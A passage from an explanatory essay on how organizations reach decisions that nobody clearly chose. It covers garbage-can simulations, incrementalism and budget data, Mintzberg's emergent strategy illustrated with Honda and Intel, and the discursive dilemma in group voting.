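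The new model reproduced five of eight properties from the 1972 paper. Most decisions were made by oversight, organizations did worse as problems became harder, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, decisions on important occasions were less likely to solve problems, and participants kept meeting the same problems. In one set of runs, about 63 per cent of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13 per cent for occasions and 16 per cent for solutions. This result did not come from the rule that Bendor and colleagues had criticized, because the agents no longer moved as a block.

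The new model did not confirm the other three properties: that organizations solve their most important problems first, that the choices they fail to make are mostly the most important and the least important ones, and that nobody can separate the effects of the different structures. It also reversed a practical lesson of the 1972 model, because restricting which problems could attach to which choices sharply increased the number of unsolved problems instead of reducing it.

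Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight dominates in the rebuilt model because three things land on the same square more often than four do. That follows almost directly from random movement. In a real organization, though, someone often calls a meeting because there is a problem to discuss, so the problem and the occasion arrive together. Important occasions solve fewer problems in the model partly because the unimportant ones are open to everyone and everything. The rebuilt model therefore shows that the main findings don't depend on lockstep movement, but it can't establish how often real organizations decide by oversight.

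Later models include chance and preferences more explicitly. The 1972 program always gives the same result once the order of arrival is fixed. Partly in response to the complaint that it was deterministic, *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) treats problems, people and solutions as queues that the organization matches at random. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) presents three models that include chance. The simulated organizations could behave chaotically in the short run but still produced predictable patterns of choice, which depended on how far members' preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to, and how often they made mistakes. If real organizations are like this, researchers might predict how often a certain kind of choice will occur without being able to give anyone's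 reason for a particular one.

### People in place of the program

Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, replaced the simulated participants with people. They recruited 64 people in Denmark and Italy and divided them into 16 groups of four. Each group played a smaller version of the model ten times, with eight choices, 16 problems and ten periods. Screens showed how much effort each open choice needed and how much it had received. In every period, each person assigned their effort to one choice without knowing what the others would do. The more problems the group solved, the better its members' chances of winning money.

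The groups made 62 per cent of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60 per cent in the matching simulation. They solved an average of 2.98 problems, compared with 2.64 in the simulation. Individuals followed the model's rule less closely. When they had at least two choices open, they picked the one nearest to completion 57 per cent of the time and the one furthest from it 34 per cent of the time. The groups also failed to improve over the ten rounds, and people said in interviews afterwards that they had confused each other as they tried to adapt.

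Knudsen and colleagues then programmed simulated participants to choose at random, who solved 6.04 problems on average, about twice as many as the human participants did. Working on whatever is closest to completion is sensible for one person, but when everybody does it, the group neglects the choices where the difficult problems are. A group can therefore leave most of its problems unsolved even though every member is trying to solve them.

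The experiment is good evidence that people in this setting behave roughly as the simulation predicts. It is much weaker evidence for the wider theory, because it removed two of the three marks of an organized anarchy. The subjects shared a clear goal, and the same four people took part in every period. A program still moved the problems around, so the researchers had built in the conditions for flight and tested how people respond to them.

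### Evidence from real organizations

Lawrence Pinfield, who studied a decision process inside the Canadian government in the 1980s, objected that hierarchy influences who participates. If rank and office determine who attends to a matter, participation is not fluid, and an investigator can explain why those people were involved without considering what else they were doing that week. The simulation can accommodate part of this objection, since some runs allowed only important participants to work on important choices. But Cohen and colleagues chose the hierarchy in those runs as a setting. Where a hierarchy has that much influence, the people who designed it also shaped the outcome, so timing alone does not explain it.

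The Bradford study found a link between a decision's subject and its course. This also counts against a strong version of the theory, because accidents of timing would have weakened that link. However, the decisions that chief executives remember are probably the ones least likely to have gone through unnoticed.

Some field evidence is more favourable. *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023) describes surveys of Japanese businesspeople that began with a search for decisions by flight. *Yarisugoshi* means roughly letting something go by until it no longer needs attention. Businesspeople at first denied that it happened, but a questionnaire survey confirmed that it did, and Takahashi published the first results in 1992. An employee who ignores an instruction until the manager forgets it has done something close to flight. But the employee may have ignored it on purpose, in which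 case there was a motivating reason.

*Planning in Garbage Cans*, a field study of five Vermont schools, found many discrepancies between how the schools planned and the rational planning method they had adopted early on. The rational method therefore described those schools badly, but bargaining or habit could also have produced the discrepancies. For companies, the case rests more on argument than on findings. *From the Ivy Tower to the C-suite* (2012) argues that a firm may have a clear goal, profit, and still be unsure how to achieve it beyond the short term. Its strategy would then have the unclear technology of an organized anarchy, though not the problematic preferences.

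Mizutani (2021), in *Problem Resolution after Ambiguity by Linkage of Constant Choice Opportunities*, studied a Japanese local government that made use of the process when it reformed its working practices. Its units had set up several occasions for making decisions before any problem arose, and they carried the results of one over to the next. A problem left unsolved at one meeting could then come up at another where people were ready to deal with it. Nobody had planned the solution, but people had deliberately arranged the meetings that made it possible, and an investigator could ask them why.

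## What reasons does policy made in small steps leave behind?

When each decision makes only a small change to the existing policy, an organization can end up with a policy that nobody chose, even if it has recorded who made each decision, when and why. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that governments make most policy in small steps like these, and that they are usually right to. This approach became known as incrementalism, or muddling through.

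### The root method and the branch method

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much each is worth relative to the others. The administrator would then compare all possible policies, from strict central control to a completely free market, and choose the one that achieved the most. Lindblom called this textbook approach the root method because it starts again from fundamentals each time.

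In the branch method, an administrator adopts a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and perhaps qualifies it with one or two others. The administrator then compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to return to the problem later. Experience with earlier steps largely replaces theory. The method leaves out a great deal, including important outcomes, alternative policies and values, according to University of Utah's *Muddling Through*.

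In the root method, people settle their values before looking for means, whereas in the branch method they choose values and policies together. Suppose two policies are alike except that one is expected to bring slightly lower inflation and the other slightly more jobs. According to Lindblom, an administrator can choose between them by deciding which of these small gains is preferable, without ranking price stability and employment in general.

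Such a choice has a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this rather than that?" The administrator chose the first policy over the second because a little less inflation seemed worth losing a few jobs. But we can't infer from this what the administrator would do if the first policy meant losing a million jobs, and the administrator may not know either. An investigator who searches the files for the policy's underlying ranking of objectives may be searching for a ranking that nobody ever made.

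### Agreement without shared ends

If nobody has fixed a policy's objectives, it is hard to judge the policy by how well it achieves them. Lindblom proposed asking instead whether the people concerned agree on the policy itself, even if they disagree about what it is for. His example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress supported it because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions.

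Lindblom called the wider process partisan mutual adjustment. Agencies, parties and interest groups each pursue their own ends, and policy emerges as they bargain with, resist and accommodate one another. He offered this in answer to the worry that the branch method overlooks too much. As *Assessing incrementalism* explains, he believed that every important value or interest has a watchdog, so if one office neglects an interest, another will defend it. He thought the result could take better account of society's values than any central attempt to consider everything.

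In the insurance case, an investigator could establish why the liberals and the conservatives each voted as they did, yet find no motivating reason that they shared. A preamble about dignity in old age might offer a justification that everyone could accept but that had motivated hardly anyone. If unions stopped asking for private pensions, only the conservatives would lose their reason for supporting the law, so the two motives predict different behaviour later. Perhaps a group can have a reason that its members lack, but agreement on a text is poor evidence that it has one.

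### Ten steps to a nearly closed museum

Suppose a town museum has £400,000 a year and opens 44 hours a week. Each weekly hour of opening costs £4,000 a year, so opening costs £176,000, and looking after the building and collection costs the other £224,000. The council won't raise the total. Every year a new cost of £16,000 comes up, and the council meets it by cutting four weekly hours.

| Year | New yearly cost | Weekly hours left |
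|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire alarms that the insurer requires | 40 |
| 2 | Higher premiums after a theft | 36 |
| 3 | Humidity control for the paintings | 32 |
| 4 | Roof maintenance | 28 |
| 5 | Rent for a dry store | 24 |
| 6 | Treatment for woodworm | 20 |
| 7 | A part-time conservator | 16 |
| 8 | Electrical repairs | 12 |
| 9 | Cataloguing a large bequest | 8 |
| 10 | Night patrols, because the building is now empty most of the week | 4 |

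By the tenth year, the council spends £384,000 on objects the public can see for only four hours a week, and £16,000 on letting people in. Nobody would have proposed this in the first year. Yet each step is easy to defend, since losing four hours of opening time is better than losing the insurance or letting the roof leak.

The minutes would explain all ten changes and together give a fairly complete causal history of the short opening hours. They would not contain a reason for preferring a nearly closed museum to an open one, because the council never compared the two. It also never considered selling part of the collection or moving to a cheaper building, since neither was a small change. The steps also depend on each other. The night patrols are a sensible response to an empty building, but the building is empty because of the earlier cuts.

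A defender of the council could say that it had a reason for the overall result, which was that it consistently put the collection before visitors. The cuts fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the council had simply dealt with whichever bill was in front of it. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask whether the councillors would have accepted all ten cuts as a single package at the start. If not, "the collection comes first" describes what they did but isn't the reason they did it.

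### Officials who did not think they made decisions

In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Carol Weiss described officials who often did not know that they were deciding something, unlike the councillors in the museum case. She and her colleagues interviewed 155 people in senior posts at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States, mainly about how they used social science research. A trial version of the interview asked what kinds of decisions they made. The question made so many of them uncomfortable that the team replaced it with one about the main functions of their jobs. Interviewees still objected to one remaining use of the word "decision", and a federal official said, "Let's leave decisions out and talk about action."

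Weiss gave three explanations. First, many people in many offices had a say, so no individual felt theirs counted for much. Second, authority was divided among levels of government, and people at each level believed the real decisions happened at another. Federal officials said Congress decided the law and the funding, state officials called themselves a conduit for funds, and local directors said rules from above left them little choice. Third, those at the top of an agency often felt they were approving bargains their subordinates had already struck.

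Her third explanation was decision accretion, the build-up of policy through steps too small for anyone to notice. She described several ways in which this can happen:

- An improvised answer becomes a precedent. A local programme with too many applicants phones a federal agency for advice, and a staff member suggests something on the spot. Programmes in three more cities ask similar questions, staff repeat the advice, and it hardens into policy.
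- One move provokes another. Each side responds to the last event until the direction of policy has changed, as in the moves by which the great powers stumbled into the First World War.
- A policy appears as a side effect. A state agency that needs more space moves to a suburb with poor public transport, and so reduces the number of staff it employs from the inner city while its equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority employees.

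Most of these are illustrations, not cases that Weiss traced through records. Her best documented example comes from Henry Kissinger, who helped run the secret American bombing of Cambodia as national security adviser. Kissinger wrote in 1979 that officials had set up false reporting for a single strike in March 1969, then repeated the procedure "by rote and without a special new decision" when the bombing became regular about two and a half months later. If so, the reason for the first false report doesn't explain the later ones. However, Kissinger had a motive to give this account, because it is easier to excuse officials for repeating a procedure without thinking than for continuing to choose deception.

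The interviews are good evidence of how officials saw their work, but weaker evidence that they made no decisions. Weiss thought they underestimated their influence, partly because months could pass between a proposal and its adoption. An official who says the real decision happened elsewhere also avoids blame for it. Weiss did not report how many officials rejected the word "decision". The chief executives in the Bradford study could name major decisions, but they could choose from those made across a whole organization, whereas Weiss's pretest asked people about their ordinary work.

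She also found that officials had trouble saying what had influenced them. Most of the 155 said they consciously used research, but only 7 per cent gave fairly concrete accounts of how. Another 22 per cent said they didn't use it consciously, though it had probably entered their thinking. They had mixed it with experience, conversation and television, and could no longer separate the sources. About 15 per cent mentioned looking for research to support an argument, often before a legislature. A budget request may therefore cite studies that officials found after deciding and leave out the research that influenced them.

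### Simple rules and sudden jumps

Government budgets allow a test of incrementalism on a large scale, because they record the size of every step. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, which compared the requests of American non-defence agencies with what Congress gave them from 1947 to 1963. In its simplest form, their model has two rules:

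xₜ = β·yₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

yₜ = α·xₜ + ηₜ

Here xₜ is the agency's request in year t, yₜ is the amount Congress appropriates, and ξₜ and ηₜ stand for that year's special circumstances. The agency asks for a roughly fixed multiple of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a roughly fixed share of the request. If β is 1.1 and α is 0.95, the budget grows by 4.5 per cent in an ordinary year (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045). Over ten years it grows by about 55 per cent, and no one has to propose an increase of that size.

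Rules like these fitted the figures closely for most of the agencies. But this is another "as if" result and doesn't show that officials had fixed percentages in mind. A close fit is also less impressive because most of a budget carries over from one year to the next. If an agency's budget grows from $100 million to $120 million, last year's figure still accounts for five-sixths of this year's, even though a fifth more money could mean a major change in policy.

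Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner combined yearly budget changes, rather than totals, from many spending categories and years into one distribution. It has far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and far more enormous ones than a bell curve, which it should resemble if budgets moved only by modest adjustments to many independent pressures. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. They argue that it occurs because policymakers can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they neglect most problems while the pressure builds, then overreact when one finally gets their attention.

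*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a common pattern in the budgets of many Western democracies and described it with a formula called a power law. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) later warned that the graphs researchers had used to identify such laws can mislead. This warning puts the exact formula in doubt, but not the finding that budgets sometimes make large jumps.

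But pooling the changes discards their order, so it can't show whether small steps add up. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) examined 3,699 yearly changes in sequence, across 60 categories of inflation-adjusted American federal spending between 1947 and 2014. They looked for runs of four years or more in the same direction, ignoring single-year reversals that the next year cancelled out. About 65 per cent of the changes belonged to such runs. In runs of growth, the median yearly rise was 6.8 per cent, but the median rise over a whole run was 112 per cent.

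They expected that if gradual change were a smooth response to gradually changing needs, the long runs would contain fewer extreme jumps. They didn't. On a measure of extremeness where a bell curve scores 0.123, changes inside the long runs scored 0.584 and the others 0.574. Six of the 202 growing runs produced half of all the growth, counted in percentage terms, and these combined years of steady increase with very large jumps. (Counting in percentages favours programmes that started small, such as housing assistance, which was under 0.1 per cent of the budget in 1954.)

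Sudden increases are more likely to leave an investigator a record of hearings, speeches and a new law, but the most visible changes do not always last. Segal and Baumgartner cite a study of over 1,000 Texas school districts in which many large jumps were reversed almost at once, and another which found that the more a state's spending jumped around, the less that spending grew in the long run.

A sudden change in policy can also have a long history of small steps. The US Food and Drug Administration gained major new powers in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The tragedy helps explain why Congress acted that year. But the historian and political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that over more than a decade, people had slowly and contentiously changed their ideas of what the agency should do. That shift, which no vote records, helps explain why the new powers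 took the form they did.

Budget figures can't show whether anyone intended the total. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, grew from about $5 billion in 1966 to $487 billion in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). Part of that growth could have come from the commitment Congress made when it created the programme in 1965, to pay for the care of everyone who qualified. Spending would then have risen with the number of patients and the price of treatment. In that case, many of the yearly increases were not decisions, and the reasons to look for are the ones Congress had in 1965. But a series of yearly bargains could have produced similar growth.

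### What survives of incrementalism

Lindblom meant incrementalism as both description and advice, and Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged it mainly as advice. He concluded that the case against the root method had grown stronger since 1959, because there is now better evidence about the limits of individual thinking and the effects of conflicting preferences on policy. He also found that incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy for making decisions, but that its main parts were thriving separately, especially in computer science and operations research. Those parts are searching close to the current solution, adjusting repeatedly in response to results, and spreading a problem over many minds. This finding corrected his verdict of twenty years earlier that incrementalism had simply faded away. He noted that people often combine the parts with optimization, the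 kind of calculation Lindblom had hoped to replace.

Lindblom revised his theory in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He separated politics that moves by small steps from analysis that considers only small changes, and both from partisan mutual adjustment. He argued that a quick series of small steps could transform a policy sooner than a rare major reform. Small steps can also serve an overall purpose. A government that wants to abolish a farm subsidy but fears protests may cut it by a tenth of its original value every year for ten years. From the outside, this would look much like the museum's shrinking hours, but here one motivating reason explains all ten cuts, and a plan written before the first cut would be good evidence of that reason.

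He also lost some confidence in the watchdogs. He now thought mutual adjustment worked on ordinary policy questions but hardly at all on what he called grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and the power of large corporations. He argued that businesses had a privileged position in politics, and that citizens had absorbed beliefs that kept such questions from coming up. If so, a full record of the options officials compared would explain why they chose one small change over another, but not why they never considered a larger one.

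## Can a company follow a strategy that nobody chose?

In *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. A researcher can then identify a company's strategy from what it did, and ask separately whether anyone intended it. For example, a government might cut a farm subsidy by a tenth every year under a written plan, while a council might slowly close its museum without meaning to. Management scholars can call both series of actions strategies because each is consistent, even though only the government intended the pattern.

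Mintzberg argued that the usual definition leads people to assume that any strategy they recognize afterwards was planned in advance. He later replaced "decisions" with "actions" in his own definition, which avoids assuming a commitment behind each act. *Tracking Strategies* describes how he used this definition to follow organizations, usually for three or four decades.

### From perfectly deliberate to perfectly emergent

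Suppose a bakery plans to open cafés and to sell bread by post. It opens the cafés but gives up on the postal business after a month. Meanwhile its drivers keep agreeing to small orders from hospitals, and after five years hospitals are its main customers. The cafés and the postal business were the intended strategy. The cafés and the hospital trade are the realized strategy, the pattern in what the bakery did. Within the realized strategy, the cafés are deliberate because the bakery planned them, and the hospital trade is emergent because nobody did.

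Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, set three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. The organization must have had precise intentions beforehand, virtually everyone in it must have shared them, and events must have turned out exactly as intended, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. In a perfectly emergent strategy, the organization acts consistently over time without intending to. Few real organizations could meet either standard, so Mintzberg and Waters treated the two as ends of a continuum and described eight types of strategy between them.

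| Type | How the pattern forms |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set out detailed intentions and enforce them with budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One person in charge follows a personal vision and can change it |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and act on it with little instruction |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad targets, and others decide what to do within them |
| Process | Leaders control matters such as hiring and structure, and others determine the content |
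| Unconnected | One part of the organization follows its own pattern, perhaps against the leaders' wishes |
| Consensus | People adjust to each other until their actions converge |
| Imposed | An outside force dictates the pattern or leaves no real alternative |

How deliberate a strategy is also depends on whose intentions count. If the bakery's head driver had been trying to win hospital customers all along, the hospital trade would be deliberate for the driver and emergent for the owner.

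### Two accounts of Honda in America

The best-known test of these ideas is Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market. Honda opened a subsidiary, American Honda, in Los Angeles in 1959. It sold 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965, according to Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron's *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda (1948–1974)* (2016). By 1974 Honda had 43 per cent of the market, while the British share had fallen from 11 per cent to 1 per cent in six years.

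The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, what British motorcycle makers could do about this. In its 1975 report, the group attributed the Japanese lead to lower costs. Large sales in Japan had reduced the cost of making each motorcycle, so Honda could charge low prices, sell more and reduce its costs further. Honda then repeated the process with larger motorcycles. The consultants had no figures for Honda's costs, so they inferred them from its falling prices.

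Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, points out that only two short passages of the report dealt with how Honda first entered the American market. A Harvard Business School case study based on the report added much more detail and made the entry look like a clear and logical plan.

The management scholar Richard Pascale doubted this and interviewed the managers who had been there. In Pascale's 1984 article, Kihachiro Kawashima, American Honda's first president, recalled having "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima had guessed that Honda might eventually win 10 per cent of American motorcycle imports. Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, did not examine the figure or set a deadline for breaking even. He told Kawashima that if anyone could succeed, Kawashima could, and authorized $1 million.

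The team took equal numbers of four models and expected the larger ones to sell best. But the larger machines could not withstand American riding. Customers reported oil leaks and failed clutches, and Kawashima had to recall the machines. That left the team with the Super Cub, a 50cc motorcycle that ordinary dealers had shown little interest in. His staff placed it in sporting goods and hardware shops, and sales rose sharply. Even the famous slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" was nearly rejected, because Kawashima preferred another proposal until his sales director persuaded him otherwise.

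### What each account explains

In 1996 Mintzberg collected old and new contributions to the dispute in *The "Honda Effect" Revisited*. He thought the consultants' report implied that managers should find a strategy by shutting themselves in an office and analysing competitors, and he thought Honda would never have found its strategy that way. He accepted that Honda had used the production volumes it built up in Japan, but said it did so only after learning which model Americans would buy. Pascale similarly argued that companies should formalize a strategy after they have stumbled on it.

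Michael Goold had worked on the 1975 report, which was meant to help the British industry choose a strategy. He had already conceded that it did not analyse how Honda formed its own. He replied that trial and error was useless advice for nearly bankrupt companies. Richard Rumelt, a strategy scholar who had written a teaching case from the report, thought that the consultants' data could not prove Honda had intended the pattern, and that Pascale's could not rule out a coherent logic behind its expansion between 1960 and 1980.

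Much of the dispute comes from treating answers to different questions as rivals. The cost account explains why Japanese companies could outsell British ones in the late 1960s and early 1970s, while Pascale's account explains how a few managers came to sell small motorcycles through unusual shops around 1960. Honda could have improvised its entry and still owed its later advantage to low costs. But the consultants did go a little beyond costs by attributing a "marketing philosophy" to Honda, partly because a personnel director told them the company asked prospective dealers about their share of the local market.

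Honda's later move into larger motorcycles was deliberate, but it was a response to a slump that Fujisawa had not foreseen. In 1966 American Honda's monthly sales fell from an average of 20,000 to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000. Fujisawa cut short a holiday, flew to the United States and concluded that the models were out of date. He then pressed the engineers in Tokyo for new ones, and larger motorcycles led the recovery. On a chart of sales by engine size, this looks like the next stage of a long-term plan.

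Mair also found reasons to doubt that the original entry was as improvised as Pascale suggested. Fujisawa overruled managers who wanted to concentrate on other foreign markets first, and Honda had already bypassed ordinary dealers in Japan by selling through bicycle shops. One history of the company reports that Fujisawa meant the Super Cub to be important in America from the start, which conflicts with Kawashima's recollection that head office expected little from it. If the history is right, the result matched Fujisawa's intention, but his intention may have had little to do with producing it. The American team could still have turned to the Super Cub because the larger models failed.

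Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, believed neither account. He argued that success in business mixes luck and judgment, opportunism and design, and that we can't separate their contributions even in hindsight. This may be true of Honda's success as a whole, since nobody can test how the company would have done in the 1960s with a different product or a less able Fujisawa. But narrower questions are easier to answer. There is good evidence, for example, that the recall left the team with little else to sell.

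### A decision made by imagining someone else's

Around the time the larger motorcycles were failing, the department store chain Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half the number of motorcycles American Honda sold in all of 1960. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. A purely opportunistic manager would probably have accepted, and nobody had ordered him to refuse.

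Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron explain the refusal by precedent. In Japan, Fujisawa had ended a profitable arrangement to supply engines to Kioritz, an agricultural machinery maker, because Honda would have had to fit its production to Kioritz's plans. Kawashima had worked under Fujisawa for years. In interviews that Honda recorded in 1998, he said that before doing anything he would think about what Fujisawa would do in his place. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that the strategy was neither properly deliberate nor emergent, because Kawashima was following the intentions he imagined Fujisawa would have, which Fujisawa had never formed.

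The evidence for this is suggestive, but it consists largely of memories from decades later. Takayuki Kobayashi, Kawashima's assistant and then head of sales, gave a more direct reason for the refusal: the team wanted to be close to customers and not depend on a big distributor. Kawashima could have learned from Fujisawa to value independence without imagining his verdict on this particular offer. No interview records Kawashima's thinking on another decision in the study, to make dealers pay before they received their motorcycles, so the explanation for it depends on the decision's resemblance to what Fujisawa had done in Japan.

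The case would also be more of a problem for Mintzberg and Waters if they had offered only two categories. Kobayashi said that the team had learned "Honda philosophy" and so did not need to consult Fujisawa about daily decisions, which is close to an ideological strategy. But the study adds a detail that the categories leave out. An investigator would not find Fujisawa's reason for refusing Montgomery Ward, because he didn't make the decision, yet his earlier conduct may have been one of its causes.

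### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel was the first company to succeed with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Ten years into the business, Intel "still stood for memories", according to an insider's account that Commoncog quotes. By then Japanese competitors were taking its customers. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, attributes their advantage partly to more automated factories and tighter production control, which meant fewer defective chips and lower costs.

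Robert Burgelman, a management professor at Stanford, studied how Intel left the memory chip business. His *A Process Model of Strategic Business Exit* (1996) traces what managers at different levels did as the company shifted resources to more promising products. Much of that shift came from a rule for allocating factory capacity. Chips are made on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number of them. Intel's planners gave priority to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer.

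Suppose a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week, and its planners first fill the orders with the highest margin per wafer. Memory chips earn $2,000 a wafer and have orders for 800 wafers, while microprocessors earn $1,500 and have orders for 500. The planners give memory 800 wafers and microprocessors the remaining 200. A few years later, competition has reduced the margin on memory to $400, and orders for microprocessors have grown to 900 wafers. Microprocessors now get 900 wafers and memory gets 100. Memory has fallen from 80 per cent of production to 10 per cent, although nobody has proposed leaving the memory business.

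Something similar happened at Intel while its leaders were still arguing about memory chips. Andy Grove, then the company's president, later recalled that only one of its eight factories was making them by the time the leaders decided to leave the business. Stanford GSB (1996) reports that many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company when its market share had fallen to 2 or 3 per cent. According to Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), top management faced the question of leaving at the end of 1984. His *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991) dates the decision to 1985.

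FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* recounts a well-known conversation from the middle of that year. Grove asked Gordon Moore, Intel's chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced the two of them. Moore said the successor would get the company out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves.

### The reason for the rule and the reason for the exit

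The capacity rule had an ordinary justification, since factories are expensive and it makes sense to use them where they earn the most. In a 1996 paper, Burgelman and Grove recommended arrangements like this, which move resources away from declining products and require managers to justify giving up immediate profits for "strategic reasons". While memory was Intel's best business, a manager could accept this reasoning without having any view about whether Intel should leave memory.

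The planners also had a reason each time they moved capacity, since another product earned more per wafer. That was a reason to give microprocessors another hundred wafers in a given month, but not to stop being a memory company. Abandoning memory had consequences that the margin per wafer did not measure, including the possible loss of skills that Intel used in its other chips.

Grove and Moore's motivating reason for the exit itself was their belief that the business had no good future at Intel and that an outsider would see this at once. That reason can't explain most of the earlier loss of capacity, which came before they had accepted the conclusion. The rule was then a cause of their decision, because having one factory left to convert instead of several made leaving cheaper and less disruptive.

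Competition would probably have forced Intel out of memory eventually even under a different rule, since most other American makers of DRAM gave up at about the same time. The rule better explains why so little of the business remained by 1985 than why Intel left it. Rumelt gives the company's leaders a larger part. In his account, Grove and Robert Noyce discussed the exit while profits from microprocessors made it easier. The two accounts are compatible if the planners shrank the business and the leaders ended it.

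### Does letting a pattern run amount to choosing it?

A critic could object that none of this shows a strategy without a chooser, because leaders who could stop a pattern but let it continue have in effect chosen it. On this view, Intel's leaders chose to shrink the memory business when they left the rule in force, and Fujisawa chose the small-motorcycle strategy when he did not interfere with Kawashima.

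The objection is right that inaction can be a decision. A manager who sees where a pattern is heading, could reasonably change it, and leaves it alone because the result looks good has a motivating reason for letting it continue. Mintzberg and Waters can accept this too, since leaders may adopt an emergent pattern once they recognize it, which makes it deliberate from then on. But someone who does not see the pattern, or sees only separate steps, has not chosen it in this sense, even if they should have noticed it.

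The objection is only partly right about Honda. Fujisawa knowingly gave Kawashima freedom because he had confidence in him. But trusting Kawashima to choose well did not mean making each choice for him, and Fujisawa often did not know what those choices were. If he had not heard of Montgomery Ward's offer, he can't have decided to let Kawashima refuse it. Once Super Cub sales were growing, though, Fujisawa had every opportunity to withdraw his support, and Kawashima returned to Japan every six months. By then his continued support was probably a choice, and the sales gave him a reason for it. But that reason can't explain why the team began to promote the Super Cub.

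The objection looks stronger at Intel, because the leaders knew the company's market share and had the authority to override the planners. It would be stronger still if they had adopted the rule in order to base decisions about which businesses to stay in on profits, because they would then have intended to leave memory if it stopped earning enough. But in the early 1980s they kept spending heavily on memory research and debated for several years whether to stay, which would make little sense if they had already settled the matter by adopting the rule.

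As with the museum council, we can ask whether the leaders would have accepted the whole pattern if they had seen it at the start. If Grove and Moore had known in 1981 that the rule would leave one factory making memory, and had kept it anyway, they would have chosen the decline. If they would have protected some memory capacity instead, they had accepted the rule but not its result. The long argument inside Intel makes the second answer more likely for 1981, though by the end of 1984 they could hardly have missed the rule's effect. A shareholder could still blame them for not looking sooner, since leaders can be responsible for results they never intended.

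## Can a group have a reason of its own?

Someone who wants to know why Intel left the memory business can start with what Andy Grove and Gordon Moore believed. But in many organizations, a board, committee or panel of judges makes the final decision by vote. Interviewing every member may not reveal the group's reason, because their combined votes can be inconsistent even when each member reasons well.

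### Three directors and a plant

Suppose a company's policy is to close a plant if it is both unprofitable and beyond repair, and otherwise to keep it open. Its three directors vote on each condition and on closure.

| | Unprofitable? | Beyond repair? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cruz | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. Boyd thinks the plant loses money but is repairable, and Cruz thinks it is worn out but still makes money. Under the policy, being repairable or making money is enough to keep it open. The board's majority votes are inconsistent, because they hold that the plant meets both conditions for closure but should not be closed. An investigator could get a clear motivating reason from Boyd and another from Cruz, but the board voted down both reasons, so the group's votes contain no reason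 for keeping the plant open.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma. It arises here because the two majorities are different pairs of directors, and only Ames belongs to both.

The same thing can happen when a group acts. In a case from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the judges vote on the result, they order a retrial by two to one, although a majority rejects each ground.

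The votes don't have to take place on the same day either. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If its members vote against cuts and also rule out borrowing, the party can't carry out all its policies together, even though it adopted each one by a majority.

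### The impossibility result

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit considered groups that judge two independent claims and also judge whether both are true together. They asked for a rule that would meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of votes, provided each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
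- Anonymity: the rule counts everyone equally, so it makes no difference which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the rule settles each claim only by the votes on that claim, and applies the same standard to every claim.

They proved that no rule meeting these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The directors' votes show why. Exactly two directors accept each of three claims: that the plant is unprofitable, that it is beyond repair, and that it is not both. A rule that ignores who cast which vote and treats every claim alike must therefore accept all three claims or none. If the board accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the claim that the plant is not both, so it must hold that the plant is both unprofitable and beyond repair, even though it accepts neither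 claim on its own. The full proof extends this to groups of two or more.

The theorem doesn't show how often groups get into this position. List had already proved that a group with an odd number of members avoids it under majority voting if they can be lined up so that, on every claim, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Discussion may bring a group closer to such an arrangement, but Ames, Boyd and Cruz can't be lined up this way in any order.

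### Ways out

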